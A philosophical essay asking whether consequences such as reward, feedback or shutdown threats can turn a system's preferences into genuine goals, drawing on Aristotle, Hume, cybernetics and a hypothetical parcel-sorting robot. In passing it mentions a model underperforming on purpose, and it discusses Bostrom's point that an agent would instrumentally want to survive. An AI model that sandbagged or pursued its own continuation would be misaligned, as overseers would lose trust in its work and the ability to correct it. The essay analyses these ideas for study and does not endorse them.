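# Can consequences turn a system's preferences into genuine goals?

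## Preferences, wants and goals, and three ways consequences might matter

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. People have goals, cats seem to have them, and engineers attribute them, more or less seriously, to torpedoes and chess programs. Philosophers study what makes a goal genuine, and not just a handy way of talking, in the theory of teleology, which covers purpose in nature and machines, and the theory of desire, which covers what it is to want something. On one family of views, a system has goals mainly because the consequences of its behaviour matter in the right way, either to what it does or to how it fares.

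Suppose a warehouse robot sorts parcels. Whenever anyone asks it to compare a sorted parcel with an unsorted one, it ranks the sorted one higher, however the question is worded. This ranking alone doesn't show that sorting is the robot's goal, because the part that answers questions may have no connection with the part that moves the arm. If so, an engineer could unplug the arm, or reprogram it to throw parcels on the floor, and the answers would stay the same. Something more is needed for sorting to be the robot's goal, and it is hard to say what.

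Language models have made this question practical, because researchers can ask them to choose between as many pairs of outcomes as they like. Researchers find that a model's choices fit a consistent ranking, sometimes one that its trainers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) points out that such a ranking does not establish that the preferred outcome motivates anything the model does. If it does motivate behaviour, the ranking is a much more serious safety problem. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) states that a model cannot strategically pursue a harmful goal, for instance by underperforming on purpose, unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Whether preferences motivate behaviour also bears on which systems are agents,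 and perhaps on which of them have moral standing, that is, matter morally for their own sake.

### Preference, want and goal

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that a system shows in its reports or choices, whether or not the ranking drives any other behaviour. The robot has one by stipulation. Decision theorists have proved that if a person is minimally rational, a large enough set of their pairwise preferences determines how strong each preference is as well as its direction. One could therefore question the robot at length and learn that it ranks a sorted medicine parcel far above a sorted catalogue, but this would still be a fact about its answers.

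A want, or desire, is a state that moves a system towards an outcome. This definition follows the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A system can have this disposition without always acting on it. Someone can want a mango but stay at home because the shop is too far away, and the robot could want to sort parcels while it sits on its charger.

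The simple form of the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. It implies that a person who stutters wants to stutter, because she is disposed to, and that a robot with a loose joint that makes it drop every tenth parcel wants to drop parcels. Defenders of the theory therefore prefer a stricter version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The robot does not meet this standard for wanting to drop parcels, because once the joint is tightened it does not look for another way to drop them. It might meet the standard for wanting to sort parcels, if it reaches around a jammed gate or takes a longer route when a belt stops.

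The action-based theory of desire is one of several. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, or to attention. Timothy Schroeder ties it to reward-based learning, so that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. A reader who favours one of these theories will think that a state which merely moves the robot is not yet a desire. That disagreement about what wanting is is separate from the narrower point that a system can rank options without being moved to act on them, as the unplugged arm shows. A ranking also does not establish which desire is stronger. On the action-based theory, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when the two compete, and the robot's answers about medicine and catalogues do not guarantee that its arm would reach for the medicine first.

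A goal is the outcome at which behaviour is directed, but accounts differ on what makes a goal genuine. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, starts from a minimal notion. A system has a goal in this sense when it tends towards some state in many different situations and holds on to it when disturbed, so that describing it as having the goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program has goals in this sense, because "it aims to capture the queen" can be the best guide to its next move. So do all living things, including bacteria, but not a pocket calculator, which has no state it consistently tends towards. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similarly permissive view of a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent in some sense, provided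 one remembers how limited an agent it is.

By this standard, the parcel robot has a goal as long as it keeps getting parcels into the right bays despite jams and spills. But Dung also describes a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, in which the system represents how valuable an outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it, and then uses both to choose. Dung uses "preferences" and "wants" interchangeably, as most people do in conversation. The robot is a reason to keep the words apart, because otherwise any preference it expressed when answering questions would count as a want by definition, when it should be an open question whether that preference guides its arm.

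Wants come in two kinds. A final want is a want for something for its own sake, while a derived want is a want for something because it leads to, or prevents, something else that matters to the system. If the robot wants parcels sorted for its own sake, its want for a charged battery derives from that final want. If it sorts only to avoid being scrapped, its want to sort derives from its want to stay in service. A system can want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Philosophers find the origin of derived wants fairly easy to explain. Someone who wants one thing and concludes that a second would help to get it will normally come to want the second. The origin of final wants is much more controversial.

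### Three senses of "consequences"

Suppose someone proposes to turn the robot's preference into a goal by giving its behaviour consequences. They could mean at least three different things.

They might mean that the robot would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. We can call this sensitivity to effects. If an engineer swaps two chutes overnight, so that a push to the left now sends parcels to the wrong bay, a sensitive robot will push to the right once it has had a chance to register the swap. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

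A thermostat reacts to temperature, but that is not enough to make it sensitive in this sense. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, making the room even colder. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues deny that the thermostat by itself is an agent, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes it on similar grounds.

Or the proposer might mean that the robot sorts because training reinforced sorting. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called this kind of process "selection by consequences", in which a behaviour exists now because of what similar behaviour brought about before. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984) applies the idea to natural selection, to the learning of individuals (whose responses are strengthened by the events that follow them) and to the evolution of cultures. It allows that the process also occurs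 in machines made by living things. When the robot's pushes landed a parcel in the right bay, they produced a reward, which made similar pushes more likely. In learning theory, "reward" means only the signal that strengthens the behaviour preceding it, so the term doesn't imply that the robot feels or wants the reward.

The third possibility is that the robot will be worse off if it fails, because the manager will switch it off. In this case the robot has stakes, which are outcomes that benefit or harm the system itself. If anything has stakes, a starving animal looking for food does. It is far less clear that losing power can harm a robot, but we can assume for now that it can.

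A system can have any one of these without the other two. Imagine that an engineer writes a planner from scratch and installs it this morning. It holds a map of the belts and chutes, predicts where each push would send a parcel, and picks a push that ends in "sorted". Swap the chutes, correct the map, and it pushes the other way. That is sensitivity to effects, yet no earlier push has shaped the planner and nothing happens to it if it fails. It is true that the engineer chose the design for the sake of its effects. But she chose it for effects she expected, whereas selection by consequences needs effects that have already happened. (If she copied the design from older planners because they had worked, there has been selection after all, among designs.)

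A robot might be trained by reward and then have its policy frozen, with nothing at risk for it. It pushes left because pushing left used to work. If the chutes change places, it will typically go on pushing left until somebody retrains it. Kenton and colleagues hold that a learnt policy of this kind is not in general an agent, although the training process is, since retraining in the altered warehouse would produce a different policy. They treat the thermostat the same way. Together with its designers it forms a system that adapts, because they would have built the thermostat differently for a heater that cools. I don't find that result strange, but it means we have to say which system we are discussing before asking whether it is sensitive to effects.

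The easiest case to build is one with stakes alone. Suppose the robot follows a fixed list of movements, written by hand and never trained, and is scrapped if it makes too many mistakes. The threat doesn't change how it moves. Even foreseeing the harm might not change what a system does. Duke University's *Teleology*, which sets out the biologist Daniel McShea's theory of goals, includes a thought experiment about a purely logical being in the path of a charging bear. The being correctly concludes that the bear will eat it, but does nothing because it does not care.

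### The puzzle about the future, and the proposal

Explaining behaviour by its consequences has long looked suspicious. Such explanations are teleological, meaning that they explain something by the end or purpose it serves, as in "The arm moved left in order to get the parcel into bay four." But the arm moves before the parcel lands, and causes do not come after their effects. Garson, a philosopher, raises the same problem for bodily organs. A kidney must already be part of the organism before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how filtering blood could explain why the kidney is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists this apparent need for backwards causation among the standing complaints against purposes in biology. The problem is worse when the action fails. If the parcel slips and never reaches bay four, there is no later event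 that could have caused the movement, yet the arm still moved for the same purpose.

Sensitivity to effects and selection by consequences can each explain how consequences matter to behavior without the future causing the present. A planner moves the robot's arm because of its current prediction, and a trained habit moves it because of pushes that worked in the past. Stakes alone don't provide such an explanation. A shutdown next week can't cause the arm to move this morning, so something in the robot's present state or history has to connect the two.

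The proposal is that the robot's preference for sorted parcels becomes a genuine goal once the right sort of consequences are in place. This is appealing because an idle ranking is one that nothing seems to depend on. The main objection, which can be called the conversion argument, is that a consequence motivates only a system that already wants to get or avoid it. A threat of shutdown, for example, does nothing to a robot that is indifferent to shutdown. Consequences can therefore turn one want into another, but they cannot explain why the system wants anything in the first place.

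## The argument that consequences only turn one want into another

The conversion argument is much older than robots. It grew out of the fact that people want most things for the sake of something else, which raises the question of where the chain of wants ends.

### Chains of wants

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts with the crafts that serve an army. Bridle-makers make bridles so that others can ride, cavalrymen ride because strategy calls for it, and the aim of strategy is victory. If people chose everything for the sake of some further thing, their choices would go on to infinity and their desire would be "empty and vain". So there must be something they want for its own sake. Aristotle expects this to be one supreme good, which he identifies with happiness, but the regress shows at most that every chain of wants ends somewhere, and different chains could end in different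 places. The conversion argument needs only the weaker claim that every chain ends.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he could give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that something must be desirable "on its own account", because it agrees with human feeling.

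Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reasoning alone can't motivate action, so feeling must be involved. People are drawn to an object or averse to it when they expect pleasure or pain from it. The feeling then extends to whatever they believe will cause the object or follow from it, and they use reasoning to find out which things those are. Reasoning directs the impulse but does not produce it. If someone is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one leads to the other won't concern them. This is the closest Hume comes to the conversion argument. He also notes that a derived want disappears when the belief behind it does. Someone who drinks a bitter tonic only to cure a cough will lose all interest in it on learning that it doesn't affect coughs.

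McShea's purely logical being, which foresees that the bear will eat it and does nothing, is a modern descendant of this passage. On the Duke University page, McShea first gives a milder case. Rain wets whatever has no shelter, it is raining, and I am outside without shelter. It follows that I will get wet, but not that I should care. Being eaten is far worse than getting wet, but the logic is the same. The being can deduce every stage of its own death, and fear will not be among its conclusions. McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) explains that wants are physical things or events, whereas logic connects propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want.

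That claim is only about what facts entail, and a fact can cause something it doesn't entail. McShea himself thinks that thoughts cause wants all the time. The thought of a crying baby evokes sympathy in him, which he attributes to the structure of his brain. An ordinary person runs from the bear for the same sort of reason. The example of the logical being therefore shows that foresight alone is not enough, but a foreseen consequence could still produce a new want in a creature with the right structure. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) take thinking to be "value neutral" and attribute the push towards action to states such as wanting. They suspect that the push comes from a larger field in the brain that surrounds and steers thought, but they call this speculative and add that very little is known about what a want is in neurobiological terms.

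### The argument in steps

Aristotle and Hume's regress can be applied to the question of how to give a system goals, though neither of them was asking it. The result is the following argument, which has four premises and two conclusions.

1. A consequence moves a system only if the system already wants to get it or to avoid it.
2. The system wants this either for its own sake or because of something further that the consequence would bring about or prevent.
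3. If it is because of something further, the system must already want to get or avoid that further thing, and premise 2 applies again.
4. These steps cannot go on for ever or run in a circle.
5. Therefore, any system that a consequence moves already has a final want.
6. Therefore, consequences cannot explain why a system has final wants in the first place, and without final wants it would want nothing.

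Premise 1 is easy to accept for threats and bribes. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He knows they will come and will hurt, and when Tuesday arrives he minds them as much as anyone. But on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Telling him more about Tuesday's pain won't change his plans, because he already has all the information about it.

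Premise 3 is related to the "desire-out, desire-in" principle, according to which reasoning can produce a new desire only if it draws on an older one. People often confuse this principle with instrumentalism, which Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. The conversion argument doesn't depend on instrumentalism, because one can think that Parfit's man is deeply irrational and still agree that a warning about Tuesday won't motivate him.

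The argument also allows that people can acquire new final wants. A woman may take up running for her health and find, ten years later, that she would keep running even if doctors proved it useless. The effects of running probably helped cause this change. But she already wanted something before she started running, and the conclusion in line 6 is about wants of that earlier kind.

### What a threat of shutdown adds

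Suppose the manager tells the parcel robot that its future depends on its work. If it doesn't sort, the probability of shutdown is 0.9, and if it does, the probability is 0.1. Let v be how much staying on is worth to the robot, compared with being off. Sorting gives it a 0.9 chance of staying on and not sorting gives it a 0.1 chance, so the value that sorting derives from the threat is

0.9v − 0.1v = 0.8v.

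If v is 10, sorting is worth 8. If v is 0, because the robot is indifferent to being switched off, sorting is worth nothing. If v is minus 10, sorting is worth minus 8, and the same threat gives the robot a motive to leave the parcels on the floor. If the manager makes shutdown follow every failure and never follow success, the multiplier rises from 0.8 to 1. Sorting is still worth nothing to the indifferent robot, because the threat only passes on the value that staying on already has.

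Where does v come from? In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its survival. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, the agent would still want to survive as a means, because surviving would let it do more to bring about what it does value. He compares this want to people's reason for filing tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in the form, but not filing it leads to trouble that gets in the way of other things.

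Suppose, then, that the robot values each sorted parcel at 1 for its own sake, cares about nothing else, and would sort ten more parcels if it stayed on. Then v is 10, and the parcel in front of it is worth 9 in total, made up of 1 for its own sake and 8 because of the threat. A second robot assigns sorted parcels no value and cares about nothing else either. For this robot v is 0, and so is the value of the parcel in front of it. The manager's threat has made the first robot nine times as keen to sort, and has done nothing to the second. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to turn sorting into a goal by attaching a penalty to failure, since the penalty worked only on the robot that had the goal already. (It would also have worked on a robot that wanted to stay on for some other reason, but such a robot would then sort only as a means.)

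The arithmetic illustrates the conversion argument but doesn't prove it. The formula includes v, so anyone who uses it already assumes that an outcome affects the robot's choice in proportion to how much the robot cares about it. Critics of the argument can accept all the numbers and still reject that assumption.

### Wants that support one another

Aristotle worried about chains of wants that never end, but a chain could also form a loop. A man might swim for his health, want his health so that he can work, work for money, and want the money mostly to pay his swimming club fees. If he wants none of these things for its own sake, he is a counterexample to premise 4. Some philosophers think knowledge works in a similar way, with beliefs supporting one another without resting on a foundation, and it is fair to ask why wants should be different.

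A numerical example shows the problem with a simple circle. Suppose the robot values sorting only because it keeps the robot on, and values staying on only because that lets it sort. If sorting is worth 0.8 times as much as staying on, and staying on is worth half as much as sorting, then sorting must be worth 0.4 times itself, which is possible only if its value is zero. Other values are possible only if the two ratios multiply to exactly 1, for instance if sorting and staying on are worth the same. But then 10, 0 and minus 10 all fit equally well, so the circle doesn't determine whether the robot cares about either thing.

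The result is different if the robot also values sorting at 6 for its own sake. The value of sorting is then 6 plus 0.4 times itself, which comes to 10, and staying on is worth 5. So a circle of wants can considerably increase the value of a final want, but it can't replace one.

Real wants form webs more often than circles, and Aristotle describes one such web. He writes that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for the sake of happiness but also for their own sake, since they would still choose each of them if nothing resulted from it. One could test the robot in the same way, by removing the threat of shutdown and seeing whether it keeps sorting. Aristotle's web is compatible with the conversion argument because it contains many final wants. The argument doesn't require a single foundation, or a final want unconnected to the others.

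A defender of webs could object that value needs no starting point, because the man's wants make sense in light of one another. This may explain why it is reasonable for him to keep the wants he has, and it might even explain why they last, if each keeps the others going. But it would be just as coherent for him to care about none of these things. Explaining why he does care requires something outside the web, such as how he came to have these wants.

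### Wants that reasoning creates

A woman with no toothache learns from an X-ray that one of her teeth will hurt badly in six months unless a dentist treats it. She feels no fear or craving, but she sees that the future pain is a reason to act, and she makes an appointment. The philosopher Thomas Nagel would call her want to see the dentist a motivated desire, meaning that she reached it by deliberating rather than having it simply come over her, as hunger does. A follower of Hume will insist that she must already have had a standing desire for her own future comfort. Nagel replies that we ascribe this desire to her only because the thought of future pain moved her, so the desire can't explain why that thought moved her.

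In a related argument, Christine Korsgaard says that whether reason can move people depends on what reason is, and that Hume assumes an answer. In the *Treatise* passage, he describes reason as "nothing but the discovery" of connections between causes and effects. A faculty that does only this obviously can't supply an aim. But if reason also includes principles about what is worth doing, then a rational person is, in part, someone those principles can move. *Empirical and Rational Normativity* counts Nagel, Korsgaard and Parfit among the philosophers who have raised problems with treating desires as causes. It also argues that talk of "motives" obscures the rational part of deliberation and choice.

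*Moral Motivation* puts the case in terms of belief. If you are standing in a railway station and believe that the airport train is about to leave, you still need to know whether you want to go to the airport before you can decide whether to get on. Examples like this make it seem that beliefs never motivate by themselves, but beliefs about what is good or bad do pick out a goal.

Hume thought that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which people know more by their effects than by any feeling. On his account, the woman with the bad tooth would have a calm passion of this kind. McShea and Babcock give a similar account of a man who doesn't want to clear the pine cones from his yard but thinks he should, and eventually does. They describe his resigned intention as the net result of competing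 wants, so they count his sense of duty as a want. It is hard to see what observation of the man or the woman could settle whether that description is right. Followers of Hume can always posit another calm desire, to which Nagel can always reply that it adds nothing to the explanation.

If Nagel is right, premise 1 is false of some beings. A foreseen consequence could move them even if they had no earlier want concerning it, as long as they recognised it as a reason. That would be a real gap in the conversion argument, but it would help little in giving a robot goals, because the recognition has to move whoever has it, and it isn't clear what would give a robot that capacity. Bostrom notes that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an extremely intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully. A belief about what is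 good also isn't guaranteed to produce movement. When the robot with the unplugged arm ranks a sorted parcel above an unsorted one, we could describe this as a belief that sorted parcels are better. That belief picks out a goal, as the airport example requires, but it doesn't move the arm.

### Wants with nothing behind them

One could also accept the regress and deny that it leaves anything mysterious. The man who exercises can give no reason for hating pain, but perhaps he doesn't need one. His hatred of pain may simply be a basic disposition to avoid it. Hume takes a similar view of passions in general. He calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it doesn't represent anything and so can't be true or false, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall can. He regards some of the calm passions as instincts implanted in our nature.

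If this is right, an engineer can give the robot a final want without giving it any other want first, by installing a robust disposition to get parcels into the right bays. The conversion argument still holds, since no consequence has produced a want from nothing, but it no longer looks like a deep problem for machines. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* reaches a similar conclusion. It considers the four main philosophical views of intrinsic desire (desire for something for its own sake) and argues that, on the whole, they give good reasons to accept that realistic AI systems can have such desires. It adds that this would give them minds only in a minimal sense, without implying consciousness, emotions or anything like a human range of attitudes.

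The usual worry about this reply is that it makes final wants too easy to have. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* accepts this result. It argues that the goals of complex creatures must have evolved from minimal ones, and that a simple circuit that holds some quantity steady, such as a thermostat, is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Readers who find this absurd will want to require more of a disposition before they call it a want. Bostrom suggests in passing that an agent's motivations may have to be integrated with its decision-making processes. The stricter version of the action-based theory of desire requires a disposition to do whatever the system believes will bring the outcome about.

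A system that meets this second requirement will, more or less by definition, be sensitive to consequences. This is compatible with the conversion argument, which is that consequences cannot produce a first want in a system that has none. Here, sensitivity to consequences is part of what it is to have a want. Someone who proposes that the robot's preference becomes a goal once it guides the arm in this way is making a claim about what caring is, rather than claiming that a threat or prize made the robot care, and the proposal has to be judged on that basis.

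A basic disposition has no further want behind it, but it can still have an explanation. Hume offers one at the end of *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, where he traces the constitution of animals, including their capacity to feel pleasure and pain, to a Supreme Will that gave each being its nature. Most biologists would now name natural selection instead. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, for example, calls the goals of organisms ultimately an expression of evolution by natural selection. This explanation of final wants appeals to consequences, namely the effects that earlier dispositions had on survival and reproduction, but it doesn't begin with anybody wanting anything.

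### Consequences that nobody foresees

Premise 1 holds that a consequence moves a system only if the system already wants to get it or avoid it. Every example so far involves a future consequence. Hume writes of the "prospect" of pain or pleasure. The logical being predicts what the bear will do, Parfit's man looks ahead to Tuesday, and the manager's threat works, if it works at all, through the robot's estimate of its chances. In these cases the premise is very plausible, because the consequence can affect the system only through the system's expectation of it, and that expectation won't move a system that is indifferent to what it expects.

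Past consequences can shape a system's behavior without anyone expecting them. The trained robot didn't have to foresee or want the effects that gave it the habit of pushing left. The rule by which the reward signal changes the robot's settings doesn't include v, so a robot indifferent to everything, including shutdown, would come out of training with the same habit. Premise 1 is therefore false if it covers consequences of every kind. To keep it true, a defender has to restrict it to foreseen consequences. The argument then shows only that foreseen consequences can't explain why a system has final wants in the first place. Whether selection by consequences could explain it remains open.

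The restricted argument still counts against many versions of the proposal. It applies to penalties, prizes and warnings, and to stakes to the extent that they are supposed to work through the system anticipating them. But it has no bearing on whether a history of selection could create a want in a system that had none.

Still, selection might build only habits rather than wants. *For a science of layered mechanisms* distinguishes true goals, which a system represents and which govern its action, from pseudo-goals, which are only ways in which evolution, learning or a designer has made it work. In a heating system, the temperature on the dial is a true goal by this standard, because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with it and acts on the difference. Saving fuel is a pseudo-goal, because the designers made the system save fuel but no part of it keeps track of fuel. Similarly,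 the trained robot may push to the left because such pushes used to get parcels sorted, even though nothing inside it represents a sorted parcel.

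## Behaviour that adjusts to its effects: feedback, fields and causal tests

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial, while the robot trained by reward to push left may never check where its parcels went. Perhaps this kind of checking separates a goal from a habit. If so, sensitivity to its effects might be enough to give a system goals. Engineers have been building machines with this sensitivity since the nineteenth century.

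### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces Wiener's ideas about purpose to this work. He came to think of a purposeful system as one that acts to shrink the gap between the current state and an intended one, such as the gap between an aircraft and the exploding shells.

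Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made this into a general theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock does not qualify, because its hands are not moving towards any final position, even though its designer had a purpose. A gun does not qualify either, because people can use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

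Suppose the torpedo homes in on the noise of a ship's engines. Its microphones pick up the noise and register how far the ship lies from the direction in which the torpedo is pointing. The rudder then turns the torpedo by an amount that depends on this error. The turn changes the error, the microphones register the new one, and the rudder responds to that. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal from the goal restrains a movement that would otherwise go too far. (In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the original one and corrects nothing.)

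The size of the correction matters because too large a correction makes the error grow. If each correction turns the torpedo by k times the error, the new error is (1 − k) times the old one. Suppose the ship starts 20 degrees to the torpedo's right. With k = 0.5, the error shrinks to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. With k = 2.5, the torpedo overshoots, so the ship is 30 degrees to its left, then 45 degrees to its right, then 67.5 to its left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such a machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. These patients have no obvious trouble at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

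None of this requires the future to act on the present. The torpedo turns because of its current error, and the explanation is the same whether or not it reaches the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues think teleology fell into disrepute mainly because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects. They keep the word but restrict it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which is compatible with determinism.

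They also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time, though their own examples cast doubt on this. A snake can strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could correct the strike once it has begun. They still class the strike as purposeful, and deny only that it is teleological in their narrow sense.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole and waits. It would be natural to say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, even though there is no mouse to send it a signal or to be any distance away. The torpedo's goal, by contrast, was a real ship making noise. If having a goal always required a signal from the goal itself, the cat could not be hunting.

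The cat is probably responding to something else, such as an old smell or a memory of mice. But then something about the cat, rather than an object in the world, has to determine what its goal is. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used the same example to show how hard it is to say what that something is. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that the cat's crouching fits equally well with its being after a mouse or a bird. Saying that the cat intends to catch a mouse would settle the matter, but intention already involves purpose, which Wiener and his successors hoped to explain without presupposing it.

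Those successors included Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, who tried to identify goals from the pattern of a system's behaviour. They named two features. On Tugby's definitions, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it makes changes that keep it on course when something disturbs it, at least for disturbances within a certain range. A falcon is plastic because it will make its way to prey from almost anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. Systems that keep something steady can have both features too. The human body holds its temperature near 37°C in many climates and compensates for a sudden chill.

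On this theory, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works now, not on its history or its designer's intentions. Accounts such as Larry Wright's differ because they depend on why the behaviour exists. A weapon could pursue innocent people even though its maker meant it for soldiers, and a machine that came together by accident could have a goal if its parts worked in the right way. The parcel robot would have a goal if it got parcels into the right bays from many starting positions and reached around jammed gates.

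The cat is still a problem, because a definition based on what a system achieves leaves out systems that fail. A torpedo that always overshoots never hits its target, but it differs from one that drifts. A definition could instead consider what a system would do in other circumstances. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out of the hole, but many cats would also have chased a bird, so this fact alone doesn't show which animal the cat was waiting for. Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become empty. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen if someone dropped the glass. Some concluded that dispositions are real properties that can't be reduced to anything simpler, and Tugby explores the same conclusion about goal-directedness.

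A different worry is that persistence and plasticity are too common. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points to a marble in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone knocks it away it rolls back, so it is plastic and persistent. The same is true of a pendulum repeatedly disturbed by gusts of wind. Almost nobody thinks marbles and pendulums have goals. Nagel himself admitted that if all such systems counted as goal-directed, the concept would apply to nearly every process and become superfluous.

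Nagel tried to exclude pendulums by requiring that independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau answers with pendulums that meet this requirement and stricter ones but still have no goal. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, the local temperature affects the band's length independently of gravity. A stricter requirement is that the forces restoring the system be independent of one another, as the kidneys and muscles are when they jointly keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. A steel bob with a magnet below it meets that requirement. Another is that the causal connections be complicated, which can be met by making the length of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

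Bedau concludes that these systems lack value, because their behaviour does no good to anyone or anything. That proposal excludes the marble by appealing to stakes, but a simpler way is to note that the marble's rolling does not adjust to its effects. If the bowl were rigged so that a roll to the left tripped a lever and flung the marble across the room, the marble would still roll left as before.

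### McShea's fields

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to how goal-directed systems are physically arranged. Natural selection explains why bacteria have a mechanism for finding food, but it doesn't steer a bacterium while it swims. On the Duke University page about his theory, McShea proposes that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving inside a larger field that directs it. A sound-guided torpedo moves inside the sound spreading from a ship, and a cell in a growing embryo moves inside a chemical gradient. Because the field is present wherever the entity starts or strays, the entity can head for its goal from different starting points (plasticity) and correct its course after an error (persistence). On his account, the future seems to guide the entity because the large field around it is directing it in the present.

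McShea explains the kind of causation he has in mind with a balloon full of helium atoms moving in every direction. The balloon hangs still in a room until someone takes it between their palms and moves it three centimetres to the left. A particular atom may move to the right during that time, but over a longer period its average position shifts three centimetres to the left with the balloon. McShea calls this part of the atom's motion "upper direction" and the part due to local collisions "free". He doesn't think the atom has a goal, but he holds that all goal-directed systems balance the two kinds of motion. An entity needs freedom to stray, since otherwise it could not show persistence, and it needs upper direction to come back.

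McShea then extends the theory to wanting. In his example, a man sets out to post a letter and reaches the post office despite stopping for the newspaper, taking a phone call in the car and making a detour around a closed road. McShea suggests that a field in the man's brain surrounds whatever produces his thoughts and movements, and brings them back when they wander. He offers some evidence from experience, which he admits is impressionistic, that wants feel large, change more slowly than thoughts, and usually can't be summoned or dismissed at will.

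This probably does not explain wanting yet. An engineer can measure the sound in the water and predict the torpedo's path from it. McShea offers no similar measurement for the want to go to the post office, and he says he is speculating. Without such a measurement, "a field directs his thoughts towards the post office" adds little to "he wants to go to the post office". The theory would explain more if neuroscientists found some slow, widespread process in the brain and showed that altering it changed what people pursued without changing what they believed.

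Even then, the theory would need to explain what each field is directed at, which is Scheffler's problem again. The ship's sound leads to the ship because it comes from the ship, but the field in the man's brain does not come from the post office, so something else has to explain why it leads him there and not to the bakery next door. An inner field at least helps with the empty mousehole, because it can exist in the cat when there is no mouse in the hole.

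Artificial systems pose a problem for McShea's claim that what directs an entity is spatially large. In the planner that an engineer wrote for the parcel robot, the instruction that parcels should end up sorted could occupy a few bits of memory, while the routines it controls fill the rest. One could reasonably say that the instruction surrounds those routines only in the sense that it influences every step they take, but this gives up the claim about physical arrangement that made the theory distinctive. Another problem is that the theory seems to count the marble as a very simple goal-directed system, because the marble moves inside a gravitational field that brings it back whenever it strays.

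If McShea is right, a suitable field would be enough to give a system its first want. But we still wouldn't know whether consequences could create such a field.

### Changing what actions do

The rigged bowl is an informal version of the test that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. The marble fails because it rolls left whatever rolling left will do. To see how a system passes, consider their example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

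0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.3, so it should go right. Now suppose someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and has learnt about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. If both change at once, right is the better choice again. A mouse that adjusts to all these changes is not going right out of habit.

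The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials. If an experimenter moves the cheese in secret, one wrong turn doesn't show that the mouse didn't want cheese.

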